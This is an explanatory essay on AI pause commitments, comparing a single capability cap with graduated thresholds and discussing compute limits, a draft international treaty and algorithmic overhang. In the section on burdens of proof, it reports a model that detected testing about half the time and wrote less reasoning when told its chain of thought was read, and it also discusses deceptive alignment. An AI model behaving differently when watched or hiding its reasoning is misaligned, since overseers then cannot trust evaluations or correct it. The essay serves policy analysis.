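# Conditional pause commitments in AI development: one cap that is later lifted, or a series of thresholds

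## What a conditional pause commitment is, and where the idea of thresholds came from

A conditional pause commitment is an AI developer's promise to stop making its models more capable at a stated point, and to resume only when it has met a stated condition. The condition nearly always concerns safety. For instance, a developer might have to show that it can keep thieves from copying a model, or tell when the model is deceiving its users. People who favour such promises disagree about whether a developer should have one stopping point or many. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described how he came to prefer many.

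Amodei gave the account in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the company's co-founders that Anthropic released in December 2024. In late 2022 he was talking with Paul Christiano, who had earlier led the OpenAI team that worked on getting language models to do what people intend. They first considered a single cap, under which a developer would stop at a particular point until researchers had discovered how to solve certain safety problems. But Amodei recalled that a single point where "you cap it and then you uncap it" had seemed strange to them, and they moved to a series of thresholds instead. At each threshold the developer tests whether the model has become capable of something dangerous, and the safety and security measures get stronger with each one.

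Amodei did not explain what was strange about the single cap, and the conversation moved on to who should write the rules. He and Christiano thought a third party should, because companies would be less likely to adopt a rival's scheme. Christiano then designed a scheme, and Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of his.

This is one man's recollection, given two years later in a video published by his own company, but documents from 2023 are consistent with it. In March of that year, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it planned to make public commitments to develop models past "a certain capability threshold" only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate both the models' abilities and their safety. Anthropic was still referring to a single threshold, though that may only be a matter of wording. When it published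 its first Responsible Scaling Policy later in 2023, it credited ARC Evals, the evaluation team at Christiano's research centre, with originating the framework; *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* reproduces the acknowledgement.

Christiano described the finished structure that year to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. A company names the threats that worry it and the capabilities it will measure. It states which test results would show that a threat is real and how it will respond. If it can't do what it promised, such as securing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which are all a thief would need), it pauses until it can. A single cap stops every developer that reaches it, however well prepared, whereas thresholds stop only those that have fallen behind on their safeguards, so a developer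 that prepares in time may never pause. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind, as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

### Scaling, and why abilities come as a surprise

Amodei and Christiano thought of putting a cap on scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computation. A language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, and training changes them a little at a time so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. A larger network can store subtler patterns, and more text and computation allow it to learn them. In the mid-2010s some of Anthropic's future founders noticed that larger systems did consistently better, and that the computation used for the largest ones was growing tenfold a year. In 2019 several of them turned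 the first observation into scaling laws, which can be used to predict a model's performance from its size and training.

Anthropic lists three ingredients of this progress: data, computation and algorithms. Computation is the easiest to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, and the largest runs are now around 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. Algorithms are harder to pin down, because a better training method gets the same result from fewer operations. To put the two on one scale, researchers speak of effective compute:

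effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here means the number of operations the older method would have needed to match one operation of the new one. If a developer promises never to exceed 10^26 operations, and its methods then triple in efficiency twice, it can keep its promise and still build a model as strong as one that would once have taken 9 × 10^26 operations.

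The numbers in that example are invented, but a cap on raw compute would have let real models through too. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

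Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, illustrates this gap using log-perplexity. This is the average of −log *p* over text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability rose from roughly 40 per cent to roughly 47 per cent. Nobody could have inferred from that seven-point rise that new mathematics would follow, and Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi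 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

Prediction is also only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers to teach it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that log-perplexity does not measure the effects of this stage. thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 stood close to GPT-4, a model almost three years older, on OpenAI's own curve, so nearly all the progress between them must have come from later stages.

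Developers therefore find out what a model can do by testing it once it exists. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, uses the word *evaluation* for the whole process of measuring a model's performance, which covers the test conditions, the tasks and the grading method. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an evaluation for biological weapons in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The evaluators measure how much access to the model raises the novices' success rate.

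A test like this can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. In the co-founders' conversation, one speaker remarked that it is easy to establish a minimum for a model's abilities and hard to establish a maximum. A model that completes the task clearly has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded if the testers had, for example, let it reason step by step or given it the right software tool.

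Anyone drafting a conditional pause has to choose between limiting training compute and limiting dangerous abilities. A developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, so a compute limit can prevent a model from being built, but compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model would be. A limit on dangerous abilities addresses the danger directly, but the developer may discover that a model has crossed it only once the model already exists.

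### The five parts of a commitment

Every conditional pause commitment, whether it has one limit or a dozen, has to settle five things.

1. The measure is the quantity that the developer tracks: training compute, effective compute, log-perplexity, or the result of an evaluation for some dangerous ability.
2. The limit is the value of that measure at which work stops. It may lie where the best models already stand or a long way beyond them, and on this depends whether the promise costs anything today.
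3. The lifting condition is what the developer must show before it goes further. Solving "certain safety problems", as in Amodei's first version, leaves open which problems and what would count as solving them. Securing the weights against a named class of attacker is narrower and easier to check.
4. The judge is whoever decides that the developer has met the condition. It can be the developer itself, an outside evaluator, a government, or scientific opinion at large.
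5. What binds the developer afterwards is the rule, if there is one, that applies once work resumes.

A single cap and a series of thresholds can agree on the first four and still differ on what binds the developer afterwards. Once a developer lifts a single cap, the promise no longer restrains it, just as its models start to go beyond anything it has tested. That is probably what Amodei found strange. In a series, the next threshold is already in place when the developer passes one.

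### Fixed pauses and unconditional stops

A pause can also end on a date. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the letter, which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

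The letter didn't tie the end of the pause to the completion of that work, so training could have resumed with the protocols half written. Nine days after the letter, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute conceded that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but argued that a pause would still help to gather the political will for them. The historical precedent the institute cited looks more like a conditional pause. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and at the Asilomar conference of 1975 they prohibited some experiments and designed rules under which others could safely go ahead.

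Amodei has never thought the 2023 proposal was a good idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues the aims its makers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is an objection to the institute's choice to set the limit at the best model of the day. It does not apply to a cap set at a more advanced level, where models have become worth studying, so Amodei could consistently have considered a cap in 2022 and dismissed the pause a few months later.

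An unconditional stop has no lifting condition. Anthropic described one as justified if safety turned out to be an essentially unsolvable problem, in which case nobody should develop very advanced AI. For a slightly less gloomy case, it suggested halting progress "in the meantime" while researchers worked on safety, which is a conditional pause. A conditional pause can also be worded like a ban. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last only until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it, so in form it is a single cap with a demanding lifting condition. If nobody could ever meet a pause's lifting condition, the pause would be an unconditional stop in practice.

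Real decisions can mix the types. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but he also announced a short pause of his own. A forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, and had put off the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company may extend the delay if the safety work has not produced results by then, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The delay therefore has both a minimum length, like the pause in the 2023 letter, and a condition.

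| | Six-month letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Anthropic's delay, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Power of the system, with training compute as a stand-in | Whether the system would be superintelligent | None: the delay covers the next model, however strong |
| Limit | GPT-4 | Superintelligence | Start of the next model's pretraining |
| Lifting condition | None: at least six months must pass | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | A higher standard of alignment and security, after at least six weeks |
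| Judge | None needed to end the pause | Scientists and the public, with no named body | Anthropic |
| Afterwards | The shared protocols, if ready | No stated rule | A trial 14-day wait before new models help to improve later ones |

There are three positions in the debate over conditional pauses. Supporters of a single cap want developers to stop at that cap until they have solved the safety problems that lie beyond it. Supporters of graduated thresholds want each developer to pause only when its safeguards are inadequate for what its models can do. Supporters of shared limits, including OpenAI's Pachocki, want companies to agree on a common first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, and then to set the next limit.

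## The case for one cap held until safety problems are solved

The case for a single cap starts with the burden of proof. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's scaling policy, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*, a forum post under the username evhub (2023). He argued that people who want a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. If they have no such condition, they want a permanent stop, which he thought unrealistic for the time being.

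Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied the same day in a comment under the name aaguirre. He objected to the words "once" and "until", because if a company promises to pause until it has the right safeguards, everybody assumes that it will eventually have them. Aguirre thought developers might reach a point, and might have reached it already, where nobody knows how to make the next generation of models safe, or whether it can be done at all. He therefore argued that nobody should presume a pause will be lifted. A developer should have to show outside bodies that going further is safe, and should stay where it is if it can't. Aguirre wanted outsiders to judge because the competitive pressure that made a company scale would also push it to end a pause early if it decided for itself.

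He added that the institute had asked for exactly this in its 2023 letter. That reading is generous, since the letter did not require proof of safety before training resumed, but his argument doesn't depend on the letter.

A series of thresholds lets a developer continue unless a test reveals a danger that its safeguards don't cover, whereas Aguirre's rule makes it stop unless it can show that there is no such danger. The two rules would usually give the same result if tests were perfect, so the difference matters most when the evidence is poor. Tests are far from perfect. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that when outside researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model detected about half the time that it was in a test. When the researchers told it that somebody was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote down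 much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it, which Aguirre's rule would not have allowed.

Supporters also think that one cap is easier to check than a series of judgments. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offers American policymakers four options, the simplest of which is a mandatory, temporary pause on making the best models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. A regulator could enforce it by, for example, requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, who works on the same project, doubts that anyone can yet decide well which models to block, and expects governments' decisions to involve contested judgment calls given the state of risk assessment. He would still give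 governments the power to block models, but he has more faith in limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

This advantage lasts only as long as the cap does. Lifting the cap requires the same kind of judgment that it had made unnecessary, and much then depends on getting that judgment right.

A cap may also push money and staff towards safety. The clearest statement of this argument comes from evhub, who favours a series of thresholds. Under evhub's plan, a company whose models might be able to seize control would have to show that it understood their inner workings. If it couldn't, it would be unable to scale and would have to move resources to the research needed to meet that requirement. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026. OpenAI stopped training Astra for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development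 slow down?*, and Rodriguez says it used the break to tighten security and run more safety tests.

But the resources may not go to safety. A company that can't train a larger model may use its chips to serve customers and have its researchers improve algorithms. Lifland reports a forecast that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days if research continued in the meantime. He thinks the figure is slightly too low, and six weeks is very short, but the forecast helps explain why the most serious proposals for a cap restrict research as well as training.

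Supporters of a single cap also worry about creeping past the danger point in small steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step up in capability carries a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that no test would reveal. A regulator might reasonably approve any one of these steps, but after twenty of them the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. This is why supporters of a cap don't want to take even the first step until they know what lies beyond it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was somewhat more permissive in *We're not ready* (2023). He described a pause that would end when it was clear how to go a certain distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before the risk stopped being negligible. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or alternating between pauses and small advances.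 If Karnofsky is right, a series of approvals could prevent the creep as well as a single cap, provided each step had to meet a strict enough standard.

### The draft international agreement

The most detailed plan for a single cap is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a coalition led by the United States and China to keep AI below superintelligence until superintelligence can be made safe. The coalition would have to reach every country, because they estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

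The treaty limits training compute, measured in operations. Its authors call their numbers best guesses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars |
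| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |

Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips that serve as the treaty's unit of computing power, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10^24 in under three hours.

The cap is well below the amount of computation used to train the best models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24. The largest training runs are now hundreds of times over the cap. People could keep using all of these models, but nobody could train another one above the cap.

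Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they settled for limiting compute. They give several reasons for setting the limit so low. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and guessing too high could be disastrous. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, so a limit at the level of today's best models would allow much stronger ones by the time the treaty came into force. Finally, they want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because after that governments would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them, which is more intrusive and might be impossible.

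Some proponents of a single cap point to treaties that set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to retire more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. They acknowledge that these precedents show states can agree to such limits, not that the limits would work for AI. Warships were also easier to count than training runs are.

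The most controversial part is a ban on research into better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Without the ban, the threefold yearly improvement would continue until ordinary consumer computers could train dangerous models. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at once. The ban would also limit how much unused progress could build up during a halt.

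To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. It probably is feasible for research that needs large teams and many chips. They admit that a few people using ordinary hardware to work on a completely different approach to AI would be harder to find.

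Enforcing the compute limits depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s (worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements would show whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory, which is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the proposal acknowledges that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors could also visit a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. If someone persisted in building superintelligence, the treaty would allow sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

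A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and either the United States or China could veto them. The head of that body could also change a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Requiring both governments' agreement makes the limits hard to raise, but it can also make them hard to lower if algorithmic progress requires it, because either government could let an emergency reduction expire.

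The treaty has no end date. The conditions for lifting its restrictions are tentative and appear only in the accompanying paper, not in the treaty's fifteen articles. They may include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. According to the paper, all this could take decades, and a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

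They concede that no government is ready to sign, and events have since weakened one of their assumptions. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI research by much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2025, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. If so, the models the treaty leaves in use could carry on the research it bans, and a ceiling on new training would no longer be enough.

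### What could count as solved

Aguirre wanted proof of safety but did not say what would count as proof. One possibility is a specific technical result. evhub proposed that developers of the most dangerous models should have to understand them well enough to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because doing so serves some other aim. They would do this through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. An advantage of this requirement is that it would be the same for every developer, but in 2023 nobody knew how to write a test for it, so evhub wanted policies to leave an explicit gap where the test would go. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* thought it could be quite dangerous to expect concrete criteria for ending a pause before researchers were ready to give them. Researchers under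 pressure to name something measurable might choose a test because they know how to run it.

Aguirre's demand that developers convince outside organisations is closer to requiring a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The judges needn't insist on any one technique, so a developer that couldn't explain how its model worked could rely on containment or monitoring. But the judges would have to be competent and independent, and they would face the contested judgement calls that Lifland expects. A safety case for one model also gives little evidence about the safety of a much stronger one. If the judges approve models individually, they raise the cap a little at a time, and the single cap starts to become a series of thresholds.

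The third possibility is expert agreement. The 2025 superintelligence statement requires broad scientific consensus and strong public support before its prohibition is lifted, and in the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to implement that prohibition. Experts could accept a method that nobody had thought of when the cap began. They are far from agreement, though. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. The statement does not specify how large a minority could prevent a consensus.

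The choice between these conditions would matter a good deal to three imaginary developers:

| Developer's position | Interpretability result | Safety case | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands its model's aims, but can't stop thieves from copying the weights | Goes ahead | Stops, if the judges consider theft | Stops, if experts consider theft part of safety |
| Can't explain its model, but can contain and monitor it | Stops | Goes ahead, if the judges trust the containment | Stops until most experts trust it |
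| Has a sound method that many researchers dispute | Goes ahead only if the method yields the named result | Goes ahead, if it persuades the judges | Stops |

Interpretability alone would be too narrow a condition, because someone could steal and misuse a model that researchers understand well. Expert agreement is the condition least likely to be met by accident, but it could keep a cap in place long after researchers had solved the problem. Scher and colleagues ask for a research record, expert consensus and working institutions, which together would probably prevent the cap from being lifted too early but also make the halt very long.

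### The cost of delay

A long halt would delay the benefits of better AI. Fist and Khan write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that these could include new cures and abundant robotic labour, and they think nobody should slow AI progress lightly. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If Amodei is even roughly right, a cap that lasted for decades would lead to a very large number of deaths that AI could have prevented.

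Supporters of a cap reply that people would keep the AI they already have. Rodriguez notes that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, everyone could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026), a column on the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause of a couple of years, argues that current capabilities are enough for years of innovation and growth, given more data centres.

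This is a good answer for a short pause, since businesses and laboratories will need years to make full use of existing models. It is much weaker for a halt of several decades. By then they would probably have found most of the uses of today's models, and cures that require better models would still be undiscovered. The draft treaty would also stop work on more efficient chips, which would keep even the old models more expensive to run than necessary.

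Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty gives up real benefits. They argue that the danger is large enough to justify this, because many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and societies take strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as accidents at nuclear plants. But people who accept the 10 per cent estimate can still disagree about the treaty, because its value depends on how much of that risk a halt would remove. A halt that left the alignment problem unsolved would only postpone the risk. Whether the treaty is worth the lost benefits therefore depends partly on whether researchers could make good use of the time.

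### What to do with the time

Amodei thinks researchers could not have made good use of a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak. That overlooks work that doesn't need strong models. In October 2023, Aguirre observed that governments and others were developing the standards, oversight and regulation that the institute had hoped a pause would make room for, but were having to do it while the technology advanced. Scher and colleagues list similar work for their proposed halt, including preparing for economic upheaval, preventing misuse and protecting critical infrastructure, as well as alignment. A pause in 2023 might therefore have been useful for writing rules, even if it was a poor time for experiments on models.

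By September 2026 Amodei had come to argue for slowing down. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels. A cap at today's level would provide that time and leave the models available for study. Amodei nonetheless rejects a pause. In the passage of his second essay that Lifland quotes, his reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

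Supporters of a single cap face a harder version of his question. If researchers learned little about alignment from the models of 2023, they may learn only a limited amount from the models of 2026 and need stronger ones to study later problems. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes there for himself, bases the case for restraint on safety work taking time at each stage of development. That is a reason to spend longer at every stage, but not obviously to do all the waiting at one.

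Scher and colleagues agree that the most difficult alignment problems will probably appear only in more advanced systems, but they draw the opposite conclusion. People might not survive a failure with systems that strong, so learning by trial and error would not be safe. They also do not expect AI to do the research for us during a short pause. Early human-level systems might be unable to solve the problem quickly, or might not be trustworthy enough to try, and stronger systems with a better chance would be more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would rather keep AI below the danger point while people do the research, for as long as necessary, even though some of what people need to know may be learnable only from more capable systems.

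Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about how long that would take. Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If Amodei's estimate is right, a cap could be lifted before people had exhausted the uses of today's models. If the safety work takes decades, successive governments in Washington and Beijing would have to keep a promise their predecessors made.

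## What goes wrong when a single cap is lifted

Suppose governments keep their promise and the safety work succeeds. Somebody then has to lift the cap. Amodei called it strange to cap at one place and then uncap, without saying what was wrong with it, but at least five things could go wrong:

1. Chips and algorithms that improved during the pause could make the first new models much stronger than the last old ones.
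2. Researchers will have gathered their evidence of safety from models weaker than those that follow.
3. The developer has made no promise to stop at the next danger.
4. One decision settles everything, so all the commercial and political pressure falls on it.
5. Somebody had to choose where to put the cap before anyone knew where the danger would begin.

### Progress stored up during the pause

A cap on capability keeps developers from building stronger models, but chipmakers can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding cheaper ways to train. Critics of pauses call this buildup of unused improvements an overhang. When the cap is lifted, a developer can use all of these improvements in its next training run.

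The size of an overhang depends on how fast algorithms and chips improve. For algorithms, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then fitted a simple equation:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *b* is the quality of its algorithms, and *k* is how much capability rises with compute alone. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share algorithms and data. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms therefore cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

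The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year.

For example, if a two-year pause on capability slowed neither trend, algorithms would improve by a factor of 6 × 6 = 36 and chip supply would grow by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. A developer could then begin its next model with up to 36 × 6.25 = 225 times the effective compute of its last one. If the pause halved both growth rates on a logarithmic scale, two years would bring only one year's normal growth, and the multiple would be 6 × 2.5 = 15.

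Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that algorithmic and hardware gains multiply in image recognition too. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known early network, fell 44-fold while hardware became 11 times more efficient, for a combined gain of nearly 500-fold.

Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took, so a 225-fold increase in compute raises capability less than it might seem. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this to argue that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a 225-fold increase is about 0.9 units, slightly less than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a 15-fold increase is about 0.45, slightly less than the distance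 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. OpenAI took more than two years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and after a pause a developer might cover a similar distance in one training run.

These figures are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range for algorithmic progress of 1-fold to 50-fold a year, which puts the two-year total between 6-fold and more than 15,000-fold. Growth has not been steady either. According to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR (formerly ARC Evals) estimates that OpenAI's pretraining scores have improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025, although measures of what the models can do show no matching acceleration. The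 comparison with GPT-4 and GPT-5 also assumes that a unit of capability means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit like this, comparable to the degree Celsius for temperature.

The best reply to the overhang argument is that effective compute would also have grown 225-fold without the pause. AI would then have been at least as strong after the same two years, unless the pause sped up research. In the second version of the example, a two-year pause would leave developers about one year behind where they would otherwise have been.

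Without a pause, developers would have released several slightly stronger models, and people would have found faults in each before the next arrived. With a pause, the world misses that experience. Whether the overhang makes a pause harmful therefore depends on whether the experience is worth more than two years of safety research on existing models. The answer probably varies with the problem. Security engineers could use the time well, but researchers may need a stronger model to learn how it misbehaves.

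### Whether a pause would slow chips and research too

A cap would remove one reason to buy chips. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 per cent of it went on serving use that brings in revenue, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The rest went mainly on training, research and free users. A company that couldn't train stronger models would save a good part of this, though it would still need chips to serve its free users.

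Companies would also keep buying chips to serve their customers. The asset manager Invesco names better models and wider adoption as the two drivers of demand for computing. Its analysts write in *Are we slowing down AI progress?* that a slowdown threatens the first, but they expect today's AI abilities to keep getting cheaper and more widely used. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the most advanced models anyway.

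Chip purchases would therefore probably grow more slowly during a pause, but they would still grow. When the cap ended, many of the new chips would already be serving paying customers. A developer that wanted to use them for training would have to take them away from those customers, which might keep it from using the whole overhang at once.

Governments could also restrict the chips directly. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by a group of researchers in Mint, proposes a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make chips that run approved models quickly but can't practically train new ones, in some cases because the model is built into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but they sell poorly because new models replace old ones so fast, and a pause would fix that. Governments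 would then phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. The supply chain gives governments some leverage because only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm.

Under the hardwired pause, chipmakers would still have something to sell. This would answer an objection a commenter made to Karnofsky's *We're not ready* in 2023. The commenter thought a pause of more than ten years that covered hardware would practically dismantle Nvidia, and that the public would never support it.

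The proposal does much less to limit algorithmic progress. According to the proposal, the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grew six-fold a year, it would be about 60 million times higher after ten years, and almost any computer could then train a frontier model. Progress would surely slow long before that, not least because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but it would have to slow a great deal to avoid a similar result.

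Scher and colleagues would ban the research itself. A milder approach is to limit how much compute companies may use to improve capability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which activities should count toward such a limit. The simplest definition covers everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exempt some work, such as safety research, and to count doubtful cases as capability work. They treat activities that use very little compute as negligible.

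That makes the rule easier to enforce, but researchers could still think of better methods during the pause and save them for later. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki believes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that pretraining could see many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. If he is right, a limit on research compute would reduce the overhang but not eliminate it.

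Nobody has paused frontier AI for years and then resumed, so the historical evidence is indirect. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the boom that followed ChatGPT as the release of an overhang. By 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were already digital. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown a thousandfold, which is good evidence that unused resources can feed a surge. But the growth took more than four years, at roughly fivefold a year, because manufacturers had to redesign chips and convert factories. After a pause on AI, the chips would already be the right kind, so the surge could be faster.

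Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expects something similar after a natural plateau in AI. Computing would keep getting cheaper, and energy and talent would keep accumulating, because many industries drive these trends and a slump in one industry may not stop them. Leicht's forecast is about plateaus caused by lost funding or technical trouble, but a pause that covered chips would interfere with the trends directly.

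### Leaking or storing

Capping raw training compute instead of capability would keep algorithmic progress from building up unused, because developers would put better methods straight into new models. But the models would keep getting stronger under the cap. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, more than half the recent rate of 0.55 for the best models.

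For the two-year illustration, the choice looks like this:

| | Reaches new models during the pause | Stored until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on raw compute | 36-fold | 6.25-fold |
| Cap on capability | None | 225-fold |
| Cap on raw compute, with growth halved | 6-fold | 2.5-fold |
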